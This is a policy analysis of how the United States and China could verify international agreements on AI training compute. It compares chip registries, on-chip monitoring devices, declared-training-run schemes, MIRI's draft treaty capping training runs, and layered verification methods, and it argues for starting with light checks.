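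Inspectors could begin counting chips within a year, but the monitoring devices need more work. Harack and colleagues estimate that this would take about five years with a serious effort. When Baker and colleagues reviewed the problem in early 2025, they found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no work. They list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEGs in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. The data center in Omaha alone has an estimated capital cost of $9 billion. More funding could speed up the work, and IFP recommends prize competitions and research programmes at two American science agencies.

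China might have a commercial reason to accept these devices. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it could replace broad bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. American officials would have to trust the devices to work even if China tried to defeat them.

The two sides need not have equal access. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company develops AI that can automate almost all remote work, and China threatens war if American development continues. The United States accepts a mostly one-sided agreement only because of this threat. China checks that the United States is moving slowly, and monitoring falls mainly on American sites because the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China might also receive access to older models or a share of the economic gains.

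### Daley's agreement on declared training runs

A milder use of the same checks would be to guarantee warning of large training runs without limiting their size. Daley outlines an agreement between the United States and China that would work as follows:

1. Each state passes laws that require its laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records.
2. A developer declares any training run above an agreed size before starting it. A run above that size is illegal unless the developer has declared it and allows monitoring.
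3. A secretariat that both states govern receives narrowly defined reports of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat requests managed access.
5. The states apply consequences they agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or a suspension of access to each other's markets.

Neither side would have to stop anything, so a state would gain less by cheating. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, successful cheating was worth five times the reward for complying, and the verifier needed a 44 percent chance of detection. If the freedom to train openly reduced that ratio to two, an 11 percent chance would be enough. These inputs are illustrative, and the ratio might fall by less because complying would also bring a smaller reward, a warning rather than a halt.

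The agreement depends on both states wanting a warning. Daley thinks this is plausible if neither expects a temporary lead to last. A state that expects its lead to become permanent would prefer surprise, and the Trump administration may expect this of its own lead. Daley presents the agreement as a test case for verification, not as a design ready for use. A real agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips.

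Detection could also come too late. Daley points out that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. At a site the size of Colossus 2, even a run of 10²⁷ operations could begin and end between two monthly reports. The secretariat would need continuous reports from the largest sites and a right to demand access within days. The secretariat would also miss improvements that need no new training run, such as letting a finished model reason for longer.

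### Gathering the chips under MIRI's draft treaty

Four researchers at MIRI wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* because they think AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict research towards superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing executive council, and other powerful states could join later.

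A cap of 10²⁴ training operations would halt most frontier development. By the draft's estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale.

To enforce this, states would locate existing chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track every new one. Koopmanschap and Barten list 16 H100s as the threshold for monitoring. If inspectors could not establish what chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The package could give high assurance before the monitoring devices are ready, mainly because proving that chips are off is much easier than proving what they computed.

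Gathering the chips also makes permanent inspection more practical. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If each site needed a team of 30, as at the Cold War missile factories, the larger sites would need about 10,000 to 40,000 inspectors, and all those above 0.1 MW would need 300,000 to 900,000. The estimates date from 2023 and include many data centers without AI chips, so they show only how much the number of inspectors depends on the number of sites.

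Koopmanschap and Barten consider this regime technically sufficient for chips already under control, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility as a last resort. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This gap matters for a treaty between rivals because the host state controls the police and the power supply. Foreign inspectors could report that a host had refused to shut a site down, but they could not force it to comply.

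Under the strictest package, inspectors also have to find the smallest violations. A violator with 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the cap in a month. Even with 16, it would take only about five years, and MIRI's researchers expect the halt might last decades. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP with the same inspectors would be much harder to break in secret, but MIRI's researchers would consider it dangerously high.

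The treaty's proponents acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and that it would give up the American lead, put sensitive information at risk and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Trump's rejection of a slowdown conflicts with the treaty's central aim, and a Chinese negotiator could object to a freeze that left American companies ahead. The proponents have drawn up a staged plan that builds towards the full agreement.

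### Whether more layers would help

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic than this comparison might suggest. They identify six "layers" of verification, each a set of similar methods that covers all four things a verifier has to establish. They claim that any one layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
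| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of its work or refuses forbidden work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; owners may have to replace chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Power and other sensors | Measured activity exceeds the declared work | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
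| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | A violator can choose a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Employees contradict one another or reveal something by accident | Well-prepared people may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages expose the violation | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The claim depends heavily on the layers being "fully implemented". The three technical layers still need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of the other three unclear. Replacing insecure chips could also be very expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The six layers are therefore a plausible research goal, but no government could rely on any one of them alone today.

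Hidden clusters are the hardest test of the claim. A chip that blocks forbidden work could be safe even in a secret building, but someone must first make sure that factories install the feature and must track down older chips without it. Baker and colleagues admit that this makes the on-chip layer only partly independent of the others. With taps or sensors, the verifier would track chips from the factory to their destruction, and chips sold before tracking began would again be a problem. Their scheme treats satellites and searches for undeclared sites as supplements rather than layers, because a determined state could evade them.

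The layers are also meant for "large-scale" computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. At 40 percent utilisation, 3,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The layers might therefore suit a cap of 10²⁵ operations or higher, but a violation of MIRI's cap could be too small for several of them to detect.

Even imperfect layers can be useful together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that three methods have a 50, 40 and 30 percent chance of detecting the same violation, and that each succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

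1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a single problem disables all three. The chance of detection falls to

0.7 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI agreements, but they suggest that reducing the shared problem would help more than adding another method. A fourth independent method with a 30 percent chance of success, exposed to the same shared problem, would raise the total from 55 to about 60 percent. Halving the chance of the shared problem would raise it from 55 to 67 percent.

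A single gap can defeat several checks. If a chip is missing from the registry, the verifier would not ask for its location, attach a tap to it or include it in a sample. A state can also disable many checks at once by withdrawing its cooperation. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, describes the treaty as a "hollow shell" from Russia's suspension of it in February 2023 until it expired three years later. Because a suspension is public, the other side knows it has lost those checks, but it would get no such warning about an unregistered chip.

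Layers of verification can also strengthen one another. A state that tampers with monitoring devices needs engineers to do it, and any of them might talk. If it builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites, it may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work. The published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, excluding Microsoft staff, and Gemini's has 1,254. A secret project would need fewer people, but each added method of concealment would still tend to involve more. It therefore makes more sense to combine methods that depend on people with methods that depend on equipment than to add several devices that rely on the same list of chips.

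### Starting with light checks

Since the packages would be ready at different times, states could begin with the lightest and add access later. Baker recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that would let states close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Albertson similarly proposes that the next American-Russian nuclear arms treaty focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. Each side would then learn more about what the other has before promising to restrict anything.

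The case for starting early is particularly strong for a registry, because someone will later have to find every chip sold before it begins. A registry could also help with export controls or theft prevention, even if states never agreed to limit AI. IFP favours measures like this, which have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks turn out to be small.

Rivals can also test equipment together before they agree on any rule. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley cites the group as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but he thinks two decades is too long for AI. He proposes short test cycles, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises, to learn what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives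 warning.

Export enforcement could provide another trial. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls. An international agency would monitor national AI regulation, and states without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. Many countries would have a strong reason to join because they cannot make such chips.

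The same incentive would be much weaker for China, which is expanding its own production, and it would not constrain the United States at all. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together, which would leave China out. Export enforcement is therefore better suited to bringing third countries into an agreement than to creating one between the two main rivals. It could show how often location checks fail or how long inspections take, but it would provide less evidence of whether these tools can detect violations by a state. Chinese officials who have seen the tools used against their companies may also trust them less in a treaty.

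Critics of a gradual approach can point to Iraq, where a clean record at declared nuclear sites gave false confidence while secret work went on nearby. An AI registry could create the same false confidence if politicians presented it as proof that nobody was exceeding a cap. Announcing stricter checks years in advance would also give a violator time to hide chips.

Weak arrangements can also last a long time. Daley notes that negotiations to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention failed, partly over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, and states did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996. In both cases, the parties had less reason to accept the harder terms because they had already secured the easier ones.

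States can reduce these dangers by promising only what their current checks can verify. Outside monitoring would support promises about large construction projects, and a registry would support limits on how many chips an owner has. A cap on training would take effect only after monitoring devices had passed a joint test and inspectors had accounted for an agreed share of existing chips. The first agreement could set the dates and conditions for each stage, so a state that refused the next stage would be breaking a commitment rather than declining a new request.

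As a small first reciprocal stage, each country could register the chips at one commercial data center and let the other side's experts try to defeat the monitoring equipment there. The trial would reveal little about national capacity, and its failures would be useful. Neither government has proposed it, but it would not require the United States to slow down or China to accept checks that apply only to Chinese sites.
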